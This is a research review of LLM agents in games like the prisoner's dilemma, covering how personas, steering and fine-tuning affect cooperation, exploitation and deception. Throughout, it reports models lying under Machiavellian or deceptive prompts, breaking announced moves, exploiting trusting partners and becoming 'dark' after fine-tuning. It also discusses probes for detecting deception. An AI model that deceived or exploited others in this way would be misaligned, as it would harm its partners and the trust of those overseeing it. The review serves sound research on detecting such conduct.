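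Across 15 runs, the cooperation rate averaged 31 per cent. Populations were largely selfish most of the time, with occasional cooperative periods. In a control experiment without personalities, where mutation changed the 16 stored answers directly, the rate averaged 50 per cent.

Randomly changing the answers would push cooperation towards 50 per cent even if payoffs had no effect, so the control doesn't show what selection alone would do. The prompt also pushed the written personalities towards selfishness by telling every agent to maximise its own money, not the two players' combined earnings. The comparison therefore doesn't show that written personalities themselves favour selfishness.

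Selection acts on an agent's strategy, no matter how pleasant its personality sounds. Agents with "caring" in their descriptions, such as "Prioritizes personal growth and recognition, genuinely caring for others' feelings," were among the best at defecting against cooperators.

### Rewriting without a direction

In *Dynamic Personality in LLM Agents*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed the deliberate push towards cooperation or selfishness. Their agents ran on GLM-4-Air or DeepSeek-V3. After each round, each agent had a 5 per cent chance of redescribing its own personality in ten words or fewer, with no instruction about which way to change it.

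In each of 50 generations, 30 agents played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma in random pairs. Copies of the higher-scoring half then replaced the lower-scoring half. The agents did not rewrite their personalities in response to their scores, so scores affected the mix of personalities only through this copying.

Most of these populations settled at a cooperation rate of around 95 or 5 per cent, about as extreme as possible when 5 per cent of moves flip by chance. Two agents that began with the same description in different runs could end up with very different descriptions and behaviour. One became "Team-oriented with strong ethical values" and always cooperated, while the other became "Cautious and selective in building trust" and never did.

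Zeng and colleagues describe cooperation and defection as about equally likely outcomes. That fits GLM-4-Air in the main setting, where 25 of 50 runs ended in cooperation and 22 in defection. But cooperation was much more common with DeepSeek-V3, where 34 of 48 runs over three settings ended in cooperation and 11 in defection, although its agents had started out less cooperative than GLM's.

The undirected rewriting probably explains why these populations settled while Suzuki and Arita's kept changing. In the earlier model, about half of all rewrites made a personality more selfish, so a cooperative population always faced new invaders. A neutral rewording of "Team-oriented, values honesty" will seldom produce a selfish invader. The smaller number of generations is a less likely explanation. With 30 chances to change per generation, a personality passed down through all 50 generations would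 be rewritten about 75 times, compared with about 50 times over Suzuki and Arita's 1,000 generations. Zeng and colleagues' populations went through far fewer rounds of selection, though.

The agents also took a Big Five questionnaire. Openness was the trait that correlated most strongly with cooperation in GLM-4-Air (0.82), while in DeepSeek-V3 it was agreeableness (0.92). But when a whole population changes in one direction, almost everything that changes with it will show a strong correlation, so the GLM result is weak evidence that openness itself makes a model cooperate.

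*Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami, 2024) used numerical traits instead. Seven GPT-4 agents had scores out of 7 for vengefulness and boldness. They could cheat on a test for about 30 extra points, and then give up 20 points to fine another agent 90. Over 40 generations of copying the top scorers, both traits fluctuated around middle values. The researchers conclude that a balance of the two helps agents survive. However, one agent in each generation also received a random new score, which would by itself pull the averages towards the middle.

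### When does aggression take over?

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write whole strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with an instruction to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral. ChatGPT-4o turned these strategies into programs, 25 for each combination of instruction, model and prompt style. A player drew a new program from its set for every match, so its success depended more on the instruction than on one lucky strategy.

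Twelve players played one another in matches of 1,000 rounds. A copy of one player, usually a high scorer, then replaced a player picked at random, and this repeated until all 12 had the same instruction. If aggression gave no advantage or disadvantage, its chance of taking over would equal its share of the starting players.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models: GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows how often aggression took over, averaged over models and prompt styles, with the lowest and highest results in brackets. With noise, each move had a 10 per cent chance of flipping.

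| Starting players | Chance if aggression makes no difference | 2025 study | 2026 extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of each, no noise | 33% | 13% (4–19%) | 13% (2–27%) |
| 4 of each, noise | 33% | 23% (15–37%) | 29% (14–40%) |
| 8 aggressive, 2 cooperative, 2 neutral, no noise | 67% | 46% (35–66%) | 42% (12–65%) |
| 8 aggressive, 2 cooperative, 2 neutral, noise | 67% | 57% (41–63%) | 65% (52–77%) |

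With an equal start and no noise, the cooperative instruction won most often in 10 of the extension's 12 combinations of model and prompt style, and the neutral instruction won most often in the other two. The difference between the two instructions matters little, because in the 2025 study both kinds of strategy mostly cooperated first and then played something like tit-for-tat.

The payoffs show why the starting mix is so important. With the plainest prompt, an aggressive ChatGPT-4o strategy earned 1.81 points a round against an aggressive opponent, and a cooperative one earned 1.55. Against a cooperative opponent, an aggressive strategy earned 2.09 and a cooperative one 3.00. In a population with four players of each kind, a cooperative player would average about 2.47 points and an aggressive one 2.08. With eight aggressive players out of 12, both would average about 1.94. Aggression took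 over in 66 per cent of those runs, almost exactly its starting share of two-thirds.

Noise raised aggression's chances in nearly every case. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise hides aggression, because players can't tell accidents from attempts to exploit them. Yet in their noisy games, aggressive strategies still earned no more than cooperative ones against any kind of opponent. Noise may help aggression mainly by making the instructions matter less. It cut the earnings of two cooperative Claude 3.5 Sonnet strategies with the plainest prompt from 2.99 to 2.07 points a round, and smaller differences in payoff make the outcome depend more on chance. This would explain why most of the noisy results are close to aggression's starting share or below it. The clearest exception is Gemini 2.5 Flash, where aggression's chances reached 73 and 77 per cent from an aggressive majority with two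 of the three prompt styles.

Asking a model to criticise and rewrite its own strategy could also help aggression spread. Without noise, Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive instruction, starting from a majority, took over in 12 per cent of runs with the plainest prompt and 59 per cent after rewriting. But rewriting also narrowed the gap in cooperation rate between the model's cooperative and aggressive strategies from 56 percentage points to 16, so the aggressive instruction that spread produced play much closer to cooperation.

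### Groups of four and groups of 64

Direct retaliation is harder in a large group than between two players. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested groups in which players saw only how many others had cooperated in the last round. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote the strategies, having been told to be either selfish or "collective", meaning concerned with the group's welfare.

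Each of 512 simulated users had one model and one instruction. After a set of games, a user compared its score with another random user's and was more likely to copy that user's model and instruction if that user had scored higher. The three games were a public goods game, a "collective risk" game in which everyone got a bonus if at least half the group contributed, and a game in which players harvested a shared resource that grew back. The table shows the population after 2,000 generations. Welfare runs from 0 per cent for the lowest possible total score to 100 per cent for the highest.

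| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

The selfish instruction dominated all three games in groups of 64. In the public goods game, this is partly because players lose more by contributing in a large group. The game doubles each contribution and divides it equally among the group, so a player who contributes 1 point gets back 0.5 points in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64.

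Collective users are also more likely to be grouped only with one another when groups are small. If half the population is collective, the other three members of a collective user's group of four will all be collective one time in eight. In a group of 64, this almost never happens. Willis and colleagues think that the high scores of all-collective groups keep the collective instruction in the population, even though selfish users usually do better in mixed groups.

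The model mattered as well as the instruction. In the shared resource game with groups of four, 84 per cent of users ended up with Gemini, split almost evenly between collective and selfish instructions. Gemini's strategies preserved the resource well in these small groups, whatever the mix of instructions. In groups of 64, they reached only about 50 per cent of the possible welfare, even when all of them were collective.

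## Can a persona lead a model to exploit or deceive other players?

A persona can lead a model to exploit or deceive other players, but most of the evidence for deception comes from personas that include an instruction to mislead people, or something close to one. The main exception is a 2025 study in which GPT-4o kept its word more often as an introvert than as an extravert. Models also break promises without a persona, so a lie is evidence of a persona's influence only if the same model lies less without that persona.

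### Defection, exploitation, deception and hostility

The examples below use the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| Term | Meaning | Example from one round |
|---|---|---|
| Defection | Choosing the uncooperative move | Both players defect and get 1 point each. |
| Exploitation | Taking advantage of a player known to cooperate | The partner has cooperated in every earlier round and does so again. The player defects and gets 5 points. |
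| Deception | Causing a false belief for gain | The player plans to defect but writes "I'll cooperate." The partner believes it and cooperates, and the player gets 5 points. |
| Hostility of tone | Using insulting or threatening language | The player writes "Only a fool would trust you", then cooperates. Both get 3 points. |

A player who defects against a loyal partner without saying anything exploits that partner but does not deceive them. Deception also doesn't always involve exploiting a cooperator, as when someone sends a burglar to the wrong room.

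Researchers often have to use rougher measures. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* counts every round in which one player stole and the other split as exploitation, even if the player who stole had no reason to expect a split. The study also had a language model label the tone and topic of each message. Tone was mostly neutral or happy, whatever the players did. Talk of vengeance was associated with rounds in which both players stole, while agents who stole from a cooperating partner tended to talk about money or practical matters. A hostile tone would therefore be a poor warning sign of exploitation.

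Studies usually measure lying by broken promises, but a player can break a promise without having planned to. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) examined 8,815 cases in which models without personas announced one action and took another. In more than half, the model's reasoning did not mention the announcement. GPT-5-nano, for example, announced that it would catch 1 fish, then caught 5 after working out that the lake could sustain that catch. This misleads the other players, but it may reflect carelessness rather than a plan to deceive.

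Counting broken promises also misses vaguer forms of deception. Milkowski (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, analysed 1,100 games of Among Us, in which hidden impostors try to avoid being voted out. The impostors mostly equivocated instead of lying outright, and this rarely helped them win.

### Machiavellian prompts in 2023

*Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2023) reports an early test of whether a prompt can make a model more deceptive. In one task, the model is in a house with an expensive item in one room and a cheap item in another. Someone who wants to see the expensive item asks where it is. In the other task, the model has a label naming the expensive item and chooses which of two boxes to stick it on. Neither task gives the model a reason to mislead anyone.

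The Machiavellian prompt asked the models to imagine that their wealth was at stake and that other people were their rivals. Before doing the task, the models described how they might manoeuvre to reach their goals, even unethically. They often refused at first. The table shows how often they chose the misleading option in 240 versions of each task.

| Model and task | Normal prompt | Machiavellian prompt |
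|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, naming a room | 9% | 53% |
| ChatGPT, labelling a box | 36% | 49% |
| GPT-4, naming a room | 0.4% | 60% |
| GPT-4, labelling a box | 23% | 91% |

Hagendorff concludes that the Machiavellian prompt made both models more deceptive. This is convincing for GPT-4, especially in the labelling task. But both of ChatGPT's deception rates with that prompt are close to half, which is about what picking at random between two options would produce. The long prompt may have made ChatGPT's choices more random rather than more deceptive.

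The prompt did not mention lying, but permission to act unethically against rivals strongly hints at it. GPT-4 also deceived without a dark persona when it had a good reason, naming the wrong room 98 per cent of the time when the person asking was a burglar.

### Amplifying dark traits inside Llama

In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) tried to strengthen the Dark Triad traits (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy) in Llama-3.3-70B by steering it with features from a sparse autoencoder rather than a persona prompt.

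To find the features, they had the model respond to 140 questionnaire items, once as a manipulative character and once as a kind one. They picked the three features most distinctive of the manipulative answers, which were labelled "manipulation and control", "disregard for societal expectations" and "acting without consequences" in the autoencoder. Next, they removed the characters, amplified all three features and gave the model five tests. The table also shows results for the unsteered model with a prompt describing it as "deeply Machiavellian".

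| Test | Baseline | Steered | Machiavellian prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Triad questionnaire, 27 items (1–5) | 2.56 | 3.31 | 4.66 |
| Empathy questionnaire, 36 items: callousness score (1–5) | 1.77 | 3.73 | 5.00 |
| 12 everyday situations: how darkly the model would act (1–5) | 1.38 | 2.15 | 4.83 |
| Moral dilemmas: harm accepted for little benefit | 20% | 48% | 40% |
| Six choices about sending true or false messages | Same answers | Same answers | Same answers |

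The steered model became more exploitative in the everyday situations. Its score rose from 2 to 4 for reporting a colleague's error for personal advantage, and from 2 to 3.6 for letting a useful misunderstanding continue. But its scores for the two situations classed as deception, hiding a car's defect from a buyer and letting a colleague take the blame, stayed at 1, the lowest possible. Its results on the message task didn't change either. In each of that task's six choices, the model knew what two options would pay it and a trusting receiver, and chose which option to recommend.

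Berg and Lulla conclude that exploitation and deception may depend on separate processes in the model. They suggest that safety training has focused on honesty, so it protects better against deception than against callousness or opportunism.

The message task is weak evidence for this. When the researchers swapped the payoffs of the two options, the model still recommended the same option, so it was not choosing based on who gained. It also gave the same answers with the Machiavellian prompt, which changed nearly every other result, so the task may be unable to detect deception at all.

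The model was able to score higher on the two everyday situations, which measure deception. The Machiavellian prompt raised the average for all 12 situations to 4.83, so if the model answered all of them, its scores on these two must have averaged at least 4. Steering may have been too weak to raise scores that started at the minimum of 1, although one callousness score that also started there rose to 2 when the researchers amplified a single feature.

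Whether deception increased also depends on how behaviors are classified. Letting a useful misunderstanding continue counted as exploitation, although it leaves someone with a false belief for the model's benefit. Claiming credit for a team's work, which counted as grandiosity, rose from 2 to 4. In the moral dilemmas, the steered model also became willing to hide a sexually transmitted disease from a partner. By a broad definition, then, deception increased. The data better fit the narrower conclusion that steering did not make the model endorse two particular deceptions, though it became more willing to benefit from concealment in other situations.

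In the dilemmas, steering in the opposite direction, which should have made the model kinder, also doubled the harm it accepted for little benefit, from 20 to 40 per cent. Some of the increase under darker steering may therefore come from disturbing the model rather than making it darker. The model also had no real partner in any of the five tests, so its "behaviour" was a number or a choice on a questionnaire.

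### What a separation would mean for players

If exploitation and deception turn out to be separate in other models, we would learn little about how an agent treats a trusting partner by checking its honesty. An agent could truthfully announce that it will defect, or send no message, and still take advantage of someone who keeps cooperating. In a negotiation, it could press an agreeable opponent for repeated concessions without saying anything false.

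Developers would then have to test for both exploitation and deception, because training a model to do less of one would not necessarily reduce the other. Games are well suited to this testing because they provide separate records of moves and messages.

A study would have to measure exploitation and deception with equally sensitive tests. One option is a repeated game in which the model announces its moves and the partner sometimes trusts the announcements and sometimes ignores them. If steering made the model defect more often against trusting partners, but it kept announcing its moves truthfully, that would be much stronger evidence than two questionnaire items that exploitation and deception are separate.

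### Training on questionnaire answers

Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, instead fine-tuned seven models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a small set of examples. Each example was a questionnaire item followed by the most extreme answer for the trait, such as "I would answer that I strongly agree with that statement." The Machiavellian set had only 36 examples.

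The researchers made eight versions of each of the seven models, 56 in total. Four were a Machiavellian, a narcissistic, a psychopathic and a combined "dark" version, and the other four were their opposites, made from the reversed answers.

The training changed the models' responses well beyond the items it used. On a different questionnaire, the Machiavellian versions' average Machiavellianism score rose from 2.73 to 4.22 out of 5. The combined dark versions accepted harm in 72 per cent of dilemmas where it served a greater good, compared with 50 per cent for the original models. Where the harm had no such justification, the rate rose from 22 to 44 per cent. Training on one trait also strengthened others, and even the narcissistic and psychopathic versions scored highest on Machiavellianism.

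Lying changed less. In three choices where a lie would benefit the model at the other player's expense, the original models lied 1.03 times on average, the combined dark versions 1.44 times and the narcissistic versions 1.62 times. In three other choices, where the truth would help the other player, the narcissistic versions were honest 1.81 times, down from 2.41.

A model that answered at random would score 1.5 on both measures, so these changes could be partly due to the models becoming less reliable. Lulla and colleagues acknowledge that the fine-tuned models got worse at following instructions. But random answers can't explain the higher Machiavellianism scores or the rise from 50 to 72 per cent in the dilemmas, so the wider spread of dark answers seems genuine.

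The study also compares the models with 318 people and reports that lying was associated with narcissism in both. But the statistical model linking the two in people predicted new participants' narcissism slightly worse than guessing the average would have. The apparent match is therefore weak evidence that the training recreated a human personality.

### A trained trait and an instructed one

An instruction applies only while it is in the prompt, but fine-tuning changes the model itself, so a trained trait can affect every later conversation, even if nobody mentions a persona. Someone playing against the model could not find the cause by reading its prompt.

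However, training a persona into a model does not always change the model more deeply than prompting it to adopt one. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Charles Darwin, who believed things we now know to be false. They used a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, to estimate whether the model represented a statement as true. On their scale, 0 is the model's average for false statements and 1 is its average for true ones.

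Prompts changed what the models said but had little effect on how they represented the facts. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in character had only slightly more effect, raising the score for the false beliefs of the figure it played by 0.05 on the scale. When challenged, the model defended those beliefs 14 per cent of the time. More thorough character training raised the score by 0.12, and the model defended the beliefs 62 per cent of the time when challenged.

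The largest change came from emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. It raised false claims about historical evils, such as denials of atrocities, by 0.28. The comparison is not exact because these claims differ from the historical figures' beliefs. The study concerns facts rather than willingness to exploit someone, but its results make it harder to assume that a model playing a liar has changed in any lasting way.

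### When the persona does not mention lying

The best evidence on whether a persona alone can lead a model to lie comes from *Psychologically Enhanced AI Agents* (Besta, Chandran and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave GPT-4o personas based on the 16 Myers-Briggs types and had pairs of agents play the prisoner's dilemma and Hawk-Dove, a game like Chicken. In each round, both agents sent one message and then chose a move. None of the personas included an instruction to lie, but the rules stated that agents did not have to do what their messages said.

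Introverts did what they had announced in about 54 per cent of rounds and extraverts in about 33 per cent. Types that prefer structure ("judging" types) were also somewhat more honest than those that prefer flexibility. Defection depended more on whether a type was thinking or feeling, with thinking types defecting in about 90 per cent of rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and feeling types in about 50 per cent. Similarly, in *NetworkGames*, thinking types often took advantage of feeling types.

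Besta and colleagues explain the gap in honesty by describing extraverts as risk-takers who manage the impression they make. GPT-4o may well have learned that stereotype. But the honesty rate also depends on how often an agent cooperates. An agent that writes "I'll cooperate" in every round scores 50 per cent for honesty if it cooperates half the time and 10 per cent if it cooperates a tenth of the time, even if it never intends to deceive anyone. The two figures also don't show whether introversion made GPT-4o more honest or extraversion made it less so.

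A direct order to deceive has a much larger effect. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) told some Gemma-3-12B agents to mislead their opponents for their own benefit. These agents broke 84 per cent of their promises to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, compared with 1.1 per cent for agents with a neutral persona and none for benevolent ones. Chang and colleagues also permitted lying in their malicious persona. Such results show how well a model follows an order to deceive, so they are not evidence that a dark personality leads to lying.

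How much an agent gained from deception depended on the game and on whether players could talk. In the two-player game, where opponents could respond by defecting, a deceptive agent earned 1.69 points a round against a neutral one, less than the 2.33 that two neutral agents earned with each other. In a four-player game about sharing the work of maintaining a common resource, players couldn't exclude anyone from the benefits. A lone deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 7.13 points a round when the players could talk and 3.76 when they couldn't. Allowing talk lowered the benevolent agents' earnings from 2.14 to 1.38.

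A better test of lying would ask the model for its plan before it writes its message. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with three leading models, without giving them personas. In the conditions with the most deception, the models had already planned in private to break more than 90 per cent of the announcements they went on to break. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break almost every announcement in another. Adding ordinary personas to this design would show whether they affect planned lying or only the moves the models make.

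### A revealed tendency or an acted role?

If a model lies more when it plays a ruthless trader, the persona may have revealed a tendency to lie that training had suppressed, or the model may have written what fits the role. The lies harm the other player equally either way, but which explanation is right matters for predicting how the model will act without the persona.

Lulla and colleagues favour the first view, arguing that such small training sets could change the models so broadly only because dark personas were already latent in them. They suggest that safety training may suppress these personas without removing them. However, training on the reversed answers lowered the average Dark Triad score from 2.73 to 1.89. If a few dozen answers can push a model either way, the fact that it is easy to make darker isn't evidence that its real character is dark.

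The acted-role view fits the prompted personas better. The Machiavellian prompt raised Llama's score in the everyday situations almost to the maximum, with no variation across five runs. This looks more like a caricature than a tendency the model normally restrains. Sturgeon and colleagues' findings also suggest that a model can speak in character without much change in what it represents as true.

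Evidence from inside the model is still inconclusive. Using a classifier on Gemma's activations, Tirapongprasert and colleagues could tell whether a deceptive agent that had promised to cooperate intended to do so. But they took the activations as the model stated its move, so the classifier may only have detected which move the model was about to write.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that it is unclear whether playing a deceptive character counts as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They distinguish strategic deception from a conditioned response, such as a dog whining at the door because whining gets it into the garden, without any idea of what its owner believes. To tell the two apart, they recommend changing the situation and seeing whether the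 behaviour changes with it.

Researchers could vary whether the model's partner in a game believes its messages. If the model keeps lying to a partner who ignores them, it is probably following a pattern associated with the character, whereas if it lies only when lying works, it is deceiving more strategically. But this test would not be enough to show whether the model itself tends to deceive or is only playing a role, because a model that plays a clever schemer well would also stop telling useless lies.

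Researchers also have to test the model without the persona, as Zhang and colleagues did at individual decisions in *ANIMASK*. Their characters crossed a line about 80 per cent of the time when the persona called for it, but the model still did so 66 per cent of the time without the persona. Much of this conduct therefore did not depend on having the persona at that moment. However, the story so far, including the character's earlier actions, was still in the model's context, so the model may have been continuing the role.

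A stronger test would combine these steps. The same model would play games with announcements, both without a persona and under several personas that do not mention lying. Lying would raise the model's score in some games but not in others, and the model would record its plan before each message. At some decision points, researchers would remove the persona and replace the earlier conversation with a neutral record of the moves. If the model had a tendency of its own to lie, it should still lie in the games where lying raises its score, and quite different personas should increase the same kinds of lie. If it was acting a role, the lies should follow each character's stereotype and largely disappear when both the persona and its earlier messages are removed.
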